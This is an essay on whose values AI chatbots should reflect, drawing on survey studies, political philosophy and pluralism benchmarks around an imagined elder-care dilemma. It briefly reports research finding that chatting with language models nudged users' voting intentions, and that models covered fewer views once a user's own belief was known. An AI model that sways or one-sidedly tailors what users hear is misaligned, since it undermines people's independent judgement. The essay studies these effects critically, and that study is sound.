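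The broad label "South Asian" also makes the results harder to interpret. Homan and colleagues estimated that South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in the first phase of data collection and an 11% chance in the last. But the first phase included raters in India, the last included only raters in the United States, and the two phases used different conversations. The drop could come from the conversations, the country, or differences among people who share the label.

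The same problem would arise in much of Africa. Desmet and colleagues found that ethnicity helps to predict most survey answers in Nigeria, so a dataset that recorded raters there only as Black would omit an important distinction. But recording people's caste, religion or ethnicity can expose them to discrimination if the data leak. A developer would need local advice on which divisions to ask about and how to protect the answers.

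### Letting communities set the rules

Surveys and panels record reactions to material prepared by someone else. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues tried to derive a chatbot's rules from what people said in discussion. They held eight online sessions in the United States in late 2022 and early 2023, two each with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hate speech first listed themes hurtful to each group, a language model turned these into sample conversations, and the researchers selected borderline cases. Participants rated how appropriate each reply was, discussed it with a moderator, and rated it again. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what people had said.

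In one sample, a chatbot told a programmer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work meant she no longer counted as underprivileged and could not get a scholarship. A participant objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage someone from applying. Similar complaints in other sessions led to a rule against assuming things about users that they have not stated. A harm score from a rater panel would have shown that something was wrong with the reply without identifying the problem as an unfounded assumption.

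Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with the rules developers had written for three systems of the time. The table shows the percentage of each set that falls under four of their ten headings.

| Type of rule | STELA | Claude (2023) | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Be helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Be humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
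| Avoid harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |

The comparison is weak evidence that marginalised communities care more about impartiality than developers do. The participants had just spent an hour and a half discussing replies that the researchers had chosen because they touched on prejudice, and this alone would bring impartiality to mind. The researchers also held no session with people outside the four groups, so the difference may be between developers and the public in general. The developers' rules are also old, and Anthropic has since replaced the list in the table with a much longer document.

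Bergman and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The participants did not use the chatbot, write the rules or have to reach agreement. Everyone spoke fluent English, and each session had only four to six people, who could hardly represent all the disagreements within their community. Some of the resulting rules conflict, and nobody has shown that training a chatbot on them would reduce harm to the people who inspired them.

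The method is better suited to discovering people's reasons than to counting how many people share them. A workshop with the imagined country's minority might reveal that some families avoid care homes because the staff don't speak their language. Those families might accept a home where staff speak the mother's language, but a survey that offered only "independence" and "family care" would have counted them as opponents of care homes. The developer could then add the language reason to a survey with an oversample of the minority and find out how many people share it.

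## What claims do majorities and minorities have on a shared AI system?

Suppose the developer has surveyed the imagined country properly and held its workshops. It knows that opinion splits 70/30 between the mother's independence and family care, and it knows each side's reasons. It still has to decide how much this split should count when the daughter asks her question. Political philosophers have argued about the claims of majorities and minorities for two centuries, but mostly in relation to laws. A law binds everyone in the country, while the daughter can ignore a chatbot, so their arguments need testing before anyone applies them to her case.

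### The majority's case

Letting a 30% minority prevail over a 70% majority would conflict with counting everyone equally, because each person in the minority would have more influence than each person in the majority. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that majority voting lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and that a vote can make principles binding, which good arguments alone cannot do.

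The philosopher Thomas Christiano has built a theory of democracy on this idea and sketches the theory in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). A government can show all citizens that it treats them as equals by giving each of them an equal say. It cannot show this simply by enacting the theory of justice it thinks is correct, because citizens disagree about what justice requires. Within limits, citizens who have an equal say have a duty to obey even a mistaken decision.

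The same theory limits what the 70% can claim. Christiano thinks equal votes are especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes, as they do in a country's laws, courts and schools. He leaves disagreements about how to live one's own life to individual rights, such as freedom of conscience and privacy. The daughter and her mother have far more at stake in the move than any stranger who answered the survey, so the survey gives the majority little authority over the advice the two women receive. If a public office used an AI system to allocate places in state-funded care homes, the 70% would have a much better claim to set the criteria, because everyone would pay for those places and might one day need one.

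One can also argue from the number of people served, since advice that favours independence suits 70% of users. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that AI researchers cite in support of adding up preferences. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. The system's score for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the people's own scores:

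*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Even with equal weights, the sum can favour a minority. In the earlier example, it favours family care because the 30% cared far more than the 70%. The larger group wins only if both sides care about equally. Even then, helping one daughter plan care at home takes nothing away from the next user, so the argument can at most justify a default answer.

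Accountability supports the majority's claim more indirectly. Voters can remove a legislature but not the staff who write a company's model policies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts elected lawmaking with alignment methods that are not accountable to the public. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that being useful does not authorise a firm to exercise power that people experience as almost governmental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts John Stuart Mill's argument that sharing political power protects people's interests.

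These are good reasons for a chatbot to respect the law. If parliament has decided that adults who can make their own decisions may choose where they live, the chatbot should treat that as settled, whatever either side thinks. The same reasons don't apply to the 70% in a survey, because they haven't debated the question and nobody can hold them to account for an answer they gave in half a minute.

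### The tyranny of the majority

Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), accepted that all authority originates in the will of the majority, yet called it "impious and detestable" to think that a people may therefore do anything. He compared a nation to a jury, which applies the law on society's behalf but has no power to change it. A nation likewise applies justice, which the majority of mankind has made. He also worried that a wronged minority has nowhere to turn, because the majority forms public opinion and the legislature represents the majority. A family that finds one chatbot's advice slanted can try another. That offers some protection, but less if the other leans the same way, as all 21 models in the Community Alignment study did.

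Tocqueville believed the danger was greatest in matters of thought, according to EDSITEment's *Tocqueville* (2018), a teaching guide. A king can punish a dissenter, while a democratic majority lets him keep his life and property but shuns him. Mill took up this point in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that social pressure can be worse than political oppression because it leaves fewer means of escape and reaches much further into the details of life.

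The daughter in the imagined country is free to care for her mother at home, but if her doctor, colleagues and chatbot all tell her to think of her mother's independence, doing so may begin to seem eccentric. The comparison with Tocqueville is imperfect, because a chatbot cannot shun her. If her relatives are pressuring her, it may be the one adviser she can consult without their knowing. But a chatbot can also give the same advice to millions of people in private, which no nineteenth-century neighbour could do. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of an "alignment-induced consensus", though whether chatbots narrow opinion in this way is an empirical question.

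Mill also argued that the majority itself benefits from keeping minority views in circulation. The minority may be right or, more often, partly right, for example about how lonely some care homes are. Even if it is wrong, people who never hear their view challenged forget the reasons for it. This is a good argument for setting out both views in an Overton answer, and it doesn't depend on the minority having any special rights.

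### Losing on every question

A minority can fare badly even if the majority behaves well. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains what Christiano calls the pure problem of persistent minorities. In this case, the majority violates nobody's rights and votes for what it honestly believes is just, but one group disagrees and so hardly ever gets its way. Christiano's clearest examples are indigenous peoples. People who lose on one issue can usually find new allies and win on another, but not when religion, ethnicity and economic interests all divide a country along the same line.

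Always siding with the majority seems much less fair when the same people lose every time than when the losses are spread across the population. Suppose a chatbot takes the majority's side on ten questions, each of which splits the country 70/30. Users lose on three questions on average, however opinions are distributed. If people's opinions on the ten questions are unrelated, only about 5% of users lose on more than half of them, and about six in a million lose on all ten. If the same people hold the minority view every time, 30% of users lose on all ten and everyone else loses on none.

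Since group traits explain so little of people's survey answers, most real countries are probably closer to the first, where someone in the majority on one question is often in the minority on the next. But a small indigenous or religious community with its own language may well live in something like the second country. The European results also suggest a mild version of the problem, since nearly the same groups scored below average with most of the models.

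Christiano's remedy is a minimum outcome standard, under which a democracy treats a group unjustly if its interests fall below some threshold, even if the group had an equal say. For a chatbot, the threshold might be that families who choose care at home get advice as competent as the advice given to families who decide against it. Ten objects that this standard has wider implications than Christiano admits. If bad outcomes can weaken the authority of a fair procedure, it is hard to see why only persistent minorities should benefit, since migrants, or criminals whom a popular law punishes excessively, may suffer worse. Developers have good reason to accept this objection, because the mother may belong to the majority on every question and still get poor service from a system that her daughter uses and she does not.

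Writers disagree about what would remedy a persistent minority's repeated losses. Su (2019), in a thesis on democracy's "constant losers", argues that they have a claim to a real voice and public justification, but not to guaranteed victories. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, holds that majority rule conflicts with political equality, because members of a persistent minority lack the power that comes with numbers, even when they have equal votes. A developer can satisfy both positions when a chatbot gives advice, since it can explain the majority's reasons to one user and help another act on the minority's. But the two positions conflict over a content filter, because it has the same outcome for everybody.

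### Agreeing on principles without agreeing on morality

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about how to live, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their experience shapes their judgement. A nurse who has seen parents neglected at home and a man whose father was miserable in an institution might both reason well and reach opposite conclusions about where ageing parents should live. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* applies this to AI, arguing that even a developer who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason. Building that morality into a powerful system would therefore mean imposing it on people who reasonably reject it.

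Rawls's answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. A group with its own moral reasons for a rule will keep it even after becoming strong enough to abandon it, unlike a group that accepted the rule only because it was outnumbered. Gabriel suggests treating AI as such a subject and aligning a system with the principles of justice that its society endorses, provided those principles have this kind of support.

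In the imagined country, both sides could probably agree that nobody should move a competent adult against her will. The 70% would say that her life is her own, and many of the 30% would say that honouring a parent includes listening to her. Both sides could also agree that an adviser should not hide the burdens of either choice. A chatbot that followed these principles would ask what the mother wants and be candid about those burdens, but it could not tell the daughter whether her mother should move. This is not a serious failing, because Rawls wanted principles for shared institutions and never meant them for running a family.

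A more serious worry is that people may agree on words but not on what they mean. Everyone in the country would sign a declaration of respect for older people, but it would not help the daughter. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including privacy, justice and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

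### Claims instead of preferences

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete. A daughter's intentions, for example, do not settle what anyone owes her mother, and "helpful" does not specify whom the system should help. They also consider both goals poorly justified because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They would instead align AI with principles produced by a process that treats these people's competing claims fairly.

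A claim differs from a preference because someone owes it to the person to take the claim into account. A stranger may prefer that a mother stay at home, but has no claim that she should. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, raises the question of whose preferences a household robot should follow if it serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Counting their preferences would be an odd way to decide what happens to the grandparent, because it would leave out what the grandparent is owed.

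The philosopher John Broome held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies this view to AI. On this view, the mother has the strongest claim in the care-home case, followed by the daughter and anyone else who would do the caring. The 70/30 split hardly matters. But the two sides also disagree about claims. Many of the 30% think a parent has a claim on her children's care, and many of the 70% would deny it or think the daughter's claim to her own life is stronger. Focusing on claims usefully excludes the opinions of bystanders, but the people who remain still have the original disagreement. This is why Gabriel and Keeling need a fair process as well.

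Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. In their view, preferences derive from people's values and reasons, and they adapt to what is available. The mother may say she prefers to stay with her family only because no care home nearby has staff who speak her language, and a system that took this as her deepest wish would be mistaken. People may also have no settled preference between options that are hard to compare. Raters' choices are mostly judgements about whether a response is, say, helpful or harmful, rather than wishes, and a majority can get such judgements wrong. If most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, training on the majority's judgement will teach the model to repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to give more weight to the people a harm would affect, partly because they tend to know more about it.

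They propose that a personal AI system act like a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user values, does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, helps her decide for herself, and respects other people's interests. For systems that affect many people, they favour norms that the affected parties could negotiate for each kind of system and that nobody could reasonably reject. The daughter's chatbot would then help her think, but not help her deceive her mother into signing a contract with a care home.

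The ideal of a good assistant is attractive, but it isn't neutral. Some of the 30% would say that a good adviser reminds a daughter of her duty, and that one who stays agnostic has already sided with the 70%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. They suggest handling disagreement by using norms that people would agree to, or by letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. They add that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Separate systems would work less well in the care-home case than for, say, recipes, because the mother has to live with the answer that her daughter's system gives.

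Hypothetical agreement depends on someone imagining what the minority would accept, and asking a language model to do this is not the same as consulting the minority. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a rule in solitary reasoning and justifying it to the people affected, who can reply. It also cites evidence that language models do not yet simulate such discussions well enough on contested ethical questions. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give controversial moral outputs either sufficient justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

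### Groups and the people inside them

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that some minorities should have rights as groups, in addition to their members' individual rights. In his view, people choose how to live from the options that their culture makes available and meaningful. Members of the majority get a secure culture without effort, because schools, courts and public holidays already use their language and customs. Members of a minority may need special rights, such as the right to use their own language in public institutions or to govern some of their own affairs, to have the same security.

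Kymlicka defended "external protections", which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, and rejected "internal restrictions", which let a group limit the freedom of its own members. The distinction applies well to AI. Making sure a chatbot works in the minority's language and describes family care accurately is an external protection. Setting it to give members of the minority only the traditional answer would be an internal restriction.

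Susan Moller Okin, an American political philosopher, objected in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that this distinction overlooks many restrictions on women. Cultures make many of their demands on women informally, at home, in marriage, child-rearing and care. Because no written rule imposes these demands, a liberal looking for internal restrictions may find none. The people who speak for a group are also often its older men, so Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

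The care-home case fits her objection well, since "the family should look after her" often means that a daughter or daughter-in-law should. Suppose that 66% of the minority favour family care, as in the earlier example, including 85% of its men and 47% of its women. Family care is then the group's modal answer, even though most of its women disagree. A developer who treated that answer as the minority's view would be passing on the men's view to the person who would provide the care.

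Critics such as the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin judged other traditions from outside and gave too little weight to the views of women within them. The objection partly applies here too, since nearly half the women in the example favour family care, and it would be condescending to assume they do so only under pressure. But this is another reason to ask them, and it does not support the most common answer.

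A group's most common answer is only a statistic. Nobody in the group authorised it, and those who disagree had no chance to argue. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, similarly criticise alignment research that treats each group as having a single, fixed set of preferences and so ignores the disputes within it. A well-paid technology worker and a content moderator with an insecure job may have little in common, even if they live in the same country. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people a system puts most at risk, whatever their group.

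Dissenters also need to be able to leave their group. According to Christiano, liberal rights protect the freedom to leave an oppressive group or speak out against it. Leaving is hard for someone who has never heard the alternatives in her own language. If a chatbot gave a woman the minority's usual answer just because she belonged to the minority, she would lose one of her few sources of advice outside the group.

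### Where pluralism stops

Both sides of the care-home dispute are well within what a fair system should accommodate, but some other views are not. One person may think a family can lock a confused grandmother in her room for convenience, but doing so violates her basic rights. Another may think public care homes should turn away members of the minority, which would deny them equal standing with other citizens. If 30% of the country believed that care homes secretly poison their residents, the belief would still be factually wrong, and an even-handed answer would be false balance. Many opinions are only partly factual, such as the view that old people decline faster in care homes, and research can test the factual part.

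A chatbot that won't recommend a policy can still explain why people support it. For example, it can reasonably give a student an accurate account of why some people want to exclude the minority from care homes, but it should not help a manager write an admissions policy that does so.

One objection is that basic rights and equal standing are themselves contested values. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider raised a version of this objection to Christiano, arguing that if courts may strike down democratic decisions in the name of equality, they may end up enforcing one controversial idea of equality on everyone. The worry is greater with AI because a private company may be doing the enforcing. A traditionalist who disputes equality between sons and daughters could say that a developer who treats it as settled has prevailed only because it owns the system.

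Christiano replies that the limit comes from the same principle as democratic authority. The majority's votes deserve respect because citizens are equals, so a vote that plainly denies some citizens equal standing undermines its own authority. A minority that asks for protection as equals likewise undermines its claim if it denies equality to its own members. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from equality, but it will not persuade someone whose authority is scripture or ancestral custom.

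His limit also covers only core democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum, and he thinks it would become too controversial if it went much further. A developer could take the same approach. The limit would justify refusing to help a family force a daughter to give up her job, but not lecturing a daughter who has chosen to care for her mother.

Gabriel replies that human rights already have wide support, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Support is widest for protection against violence, but agreement on that leaves most questions open. Support is thinner for positive entitlements to goods and services. It is also unclear how rights that people hold against states translate into rules for a chatbot. A commenter on the 2022 forum post proposed that AI should obey human authorities within the limits of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.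 Another answered that human rights law is so weakly enforced that a machine which followed it rigidly would change the world drastically.

A system without limits would not be neutral either, because it would serve the user and not the other people affected, such as the grandmother behind the locked door. This doesn't prove that any particular limit is right, but it means that the traditionalist and the developer are both defending a contested value and owe each other reasons. Because the developer has the power, it should also publish the limit and leave it open to challenge. Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to the morality of the present. In much of the world, a chatbot that reflected the moral consensus of 1950 would have told a gay man that he was ill or a criminal, and most raters would have approved.

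## When should an AI answer that it depends on who is asked?

The daughter's question still has at least two defensible answers after we rule out advice that violates somebody's basic rights. The chatbot could tell her that the answer depends on who is asked. That reply can evade her question, or it can begin an Overton answer that helps her decide.

### The case for the answer

When people disagree about values, "it depends on who is asked" is an accurate answer. A chatbot that presented either independence or family care as the settled view would misinform the daughter about the society she lives in. Giving this answer also shows respect for people on both sides, because it presents them as having reasons for their views rather than as needing correction.

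The case is stronger because a chatbot has many users and tends to lean the same way in every conversation. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, reports an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had told the models only to converse and include their own thoughts, not to persuade anyone. If one-sided advice on elder care had a two-point effect on a million families, about 20,000 would lean towards a different decision.

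The answer also lets people in a minority see their view acknowledged. If the daughter reads that many people share her relatives' expectations and why they do, she can judge those expectations on their merits.

### Disagreement does not make everyone right

"It depends on who is asked" can mean that different people give different answers. It can also mean that each person is right by their own standards, and that no further standard makes one answer better than another. A survey can confirm the first claim but not the second, which is moral relativism.

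Disagreement about a moral question does not imply that the right answer depends on who is asked. People once disagreed about whether one person may own another, but few would now say only that slaveholders were right by their own standards. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that prejudice against Roma is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and they still call discrimination against Roma unethical. Some philosophers defend relativism, but they need more than the existence of disagreement to do so, because whether relativism is true does not depend on how many people agree.

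Relativism would also be a poor foundation for the case above. Respect for people who differ is itself a value, and imposing one view on everyone is right by the standards of someone who wants to do so. Relativism wouldn't help the daughter either, because she is trying to work out which view is better and may not yet have settled standards of her own.

The right decision can also depend on the family's circumstances, and one needn't be a relativist to think so. Someone certain that a competent mother's wishes should decide the matter will still recommend a care home for one mother and a relative's spare room for another. Much of the usefulness of "it depends" comes from recognizing such differences in circumstances.

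### Three answers to the daughter

A bare answer might read:

> It depends on your values. Every family is different, and there is no right or wrong answer.

The daughter knew that families differ, and the last clause has slipped from disagreement into relativism. A list of what each group thinks contains more information:

> Most people in this country think your mother should choose for herself. People from the minority believe the family should look after her.

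This tells her about other people's opinions without giving her any means of judging between them. An answer with reasons might read:

> I would start by asking your mother what she wants, ideally when she isn't worried about upsetting you. Many people would then do what she says, because she will live with the result every day. This makes most sense if she understands both choices and there is a care home where she could be content. Many others would first try to keep her with the family, because they think children owe their parents that care, or because relatives know her better than staff could. This makes most sense if she would welcome it, someone has room and is willing, and you have a plan for the nights and for when she needs nursing. If you would be the one caring for her, how much could you manage?

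The daughter can check each of these conditions against her own family, and she can disagree with a reason in a way she can't with a percentage. The answer isn't perfectly neutral, because starting with the mother's wishes is closer to the majority's view, but both sides could probably accept it as a starting point.

The answer that gives reasons doesn't name a group, and naming one wouldn't improve it. In a country where the groups differ only as much as they usually do, "People from the minority believe the family should look after her" would present a modest difference in frequency as a trait of the whole group, and would be false of most of its members. Saying that the belief is "somewhat more common in the minority" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the daughter much. Naming a group makes sense when she asks about it, or when the view comes from an identifiable source, such as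 the published teaching of a church. Even then, the chatbot should attribute the view to the teaching, because many members of the church will not follow it.

### From single verdicts to several perspectives

Early work on machine ethics aimed to give one answer to each moral question. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model that gave a short moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. On examples it had not seen, its verdict matched the crowdsourced one 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The public sent the online version more than four million queries.

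Talat and colleagues objected to the whole idea of modelling people's average moral judgements, as Delphi did. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. The answers to moral questions can't be checked in this way, so the average judgement mostly reflects the majority or the status quo. Jiang and colleagues said they were only describing people's moral judgements, but showing a user the answer "it's wrong" is also prescriptive. Delphi also gave no reasons, so a user who disagreed had no argument to respond to. Talat and colleagues think that societies form their ethics through open dispute, and that replacing the dispute with a machine's average of current views cuts that process short.

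Their criticism is strongest for questions like the daughter's. The developers treated the majority vote of three crowdworkers as the correct label, which exaggerates the majority, and giving a single verdict then hides the disagreement completely. The criticism is weaker for everyday cases, such as helping a friend spread fake news. Delphi's verdict was that this is bad, and describing different perspectives would add little. Jiang and colleagues also say that collecting people's judgements is only half of a method they take from Rawls. In the other half, which Delphi lacked, principles of justice correct widely held beliefs.

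*Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant to discuss a dilemma instead of giving a verdict. It searched a large pool of moral rules for up to three that seemed relevant, then had a language model write a passage guided by each. The researchers gave it 130 readers' dilemmas that philosophers had answered in a *New York Times* column. Human judges, who did not know who wrote which answers, found more than one perspective in 62% of the system's answers and 67% of the philosophers'.

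The near-tie makes the system look better than it is, because an answer can include two perspectives that don't disagree. For example, one reader asked what to do about a housemate who planned to quarantine in their shared flat after a holiday during the Covid-19 pandemic. The system chose two rules, which were to tell the housemate about the risk to others and not to meet friends who have the flu. Both are about avoiding infection, and a person could hold both.

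Later models combined perspectives without a special system. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment training shifts models towards longer answers, each covering what the model would previously have spread over several. So although training can reduce the variety between answers, some of that variety reappears within each answer. This helps a minority only if the model expressed that minority's view before alignment training.

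### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes asking people on each side of a controversy whether an AI system's answer fairly includes their perspective, because an answer that sets out both views may still seem unfair to either side. The system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve, with the same percentage approving on both sides. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

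Suppose a developer shows five answers to people on both sides of the care-home question. The figures are invented, and the last column shows approval in the whole country, with the two sides weighted 70/30.

| Answer | Independence side | Family-care side | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence only | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Family care only | 35% | 85% | 50% |
| "Ask a professional" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
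| Both views, warmer towards independence | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |
| Both views, evenly presented | 70% | 68% | 69.4% |

Both sides approve equally of "Ask a professional", but the developer discards it because both prefer either of the answers that give both views. The other four answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, which means that no alternative in the table pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From these, the developer picks the even presentation, which has the smallest gap in approval. A developer who maximised approval across the whole country would choose the version warmer towards independence, because the majority's approval counts for more. Maximum equal approval protects the smaller side because it ignores the size of each.

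This rule has drawbacks. A view with 3% support would count as much as one with 97%, unless somebody first decided that it was too rare to be a side. A side can also gain by being hard to please. If only 50% of the family-care side approved of the even presentation, but 62% of the independence side and 65% of the family-care side approved of a version that leaned towards family care, the rule would choose the leaning version. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a later study by Stray and four colleagues, allows for other balances, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side, but a proportional balance would bring back the majority's advantage.

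Stray argues that the simpler goal of an AI system that never changes anyone's mind would be worse. A developer could train a model to have no effect on people's voting intentions, but the model would then have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone. If the daughter has never thought about who will cover the nights, she should be able to change her mind after reading about it.

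### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Even an answer that all sides approve of equally is not neutral in every sense. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, partly because inaction favours the stronger side. Trying to be neutral also expresses values such as tolerance and civility. The middle of a spectrum is a position too, as paid help at home is in the debate about elder care. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of the intentions behind it, so nobody could confirm that it was neutral. Because chance affects a model's wording, a model that was neutral on average would still lean one way in some replies.

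These arguments succeed against neutrality towards everything. They do less damage to a modest aim, such as fairness between two views on one question, provided that the developer admits the aim rests on a commitment to tolerance. Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it:

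- In a single answer, the AI system can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias.
- Across all its answers, the system can treat every user alike or mirror each user's own leaning, or the developer can publish the system's leanings.
- Across the whole market, systems with different leanings can offset one another.

Fisher and colleagues compare eight approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. They rate setting out reasonable views as useful, fair and good for user control, but not as safe or clear, because a long answer can overload the reader and make weak views seem more credible than they are. Treating every user alike falls short only on user control. A developer could combine the two by giving every daughter who describes the same circumstances the same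 answer with reasons, whatever her name or religion.

### How many views do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of opinion a model's answer includes. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics and personal values. For three of the questions, each participant wrote a short opinion, voted on other participants' opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. An algorithm then sorted people into viewpoints by their votes. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the model's answer at least 4 on average.

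Participants' votes on one question, whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad rights to own guns, revealed six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. A second score, which weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, would be 0.66. An answer can therefore represent most participants and still omit most viewpoints.

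The eight models averaged 0.39. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and the models covered a little over two. Pooling the best answers from all eight models would have raised the score only to 0.69. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48, and seven of the eight scored below the 0.52 that a model would get by always covering only the largest viewpoint.

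This last result seems to conflict with the evidence that training favours majority views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large cluster often disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The test is also strict, so the scores probably understate how many views the answers mention. For example, a daughter who favours family care might give a 3 to an answer that describes her view fairly in two sentences and then describes the other side's. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

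The benchmark groups people by their opinions, so it does not require the assumption that members of an ethnic or religious group all share one view. But it cannot show whether members of a particular minority feel represented.

Adding views always helps a coverage score, even if some of the views are invented. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend pairing it with a second measure:

coverage = supported views in the answer ÷ all supported views,

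validity = supported views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer.

If people in the imagined country hold four distinct views on elder care, and an answer gives two of those views and one that nobody holds, its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. The evaluator must also count paraphrases of the same view as one, which is difficult. According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark in which models count the opinions in a text, leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread passages that concede a point to the other side.

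Developers have started to train models directly for coverage, so the details of the scoring matter more. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tested such models on the same 60 questions, with another model as the judge. The original judge estimates whether one user would feel that the whole answer represents her view. The researchers rewrote its instructions because some of their models deliberately give a wider range of views. The change is reasonable and they disclose it, but their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It also shows that the goal is ambiguous, since a person can find her view in an answer without feeling that the whole answer speaks for her.

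Coverage also depends on what the user reveals. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split real people's replies to open questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Coverage fell once the user's own belief was known. A daughter who says she has always believed in family care may therefore hear less about the alternative, though she never asked the chatbot to leave it out.

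### How people react to balanced answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray and his colleagues tested maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts. Five models from early 2026 or before answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and another that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing where it came from. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

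| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative view only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal view only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both views (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People's approval fell by only about 0.06 when an answer included the other side's view as well as their own. The two sides' approval was as close for Grok's usual answers as for answers with both views, but both sides liked Grok's answers less, which is why the definition requires maximum approval as well as equal approval. Answers with both views came closest to the ideal on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%.

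Some cases were harder than the averages suggest. When the answer also gave the other side's view, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "they are wrong" and no other perspective deserved consideration. Participants also praised the balanced answers as clear and concise less often than the models' usual ones. They were judging answers to strangers' questions about public policy, so the results may not apply to a daughter who has to make a decision about her own mother.

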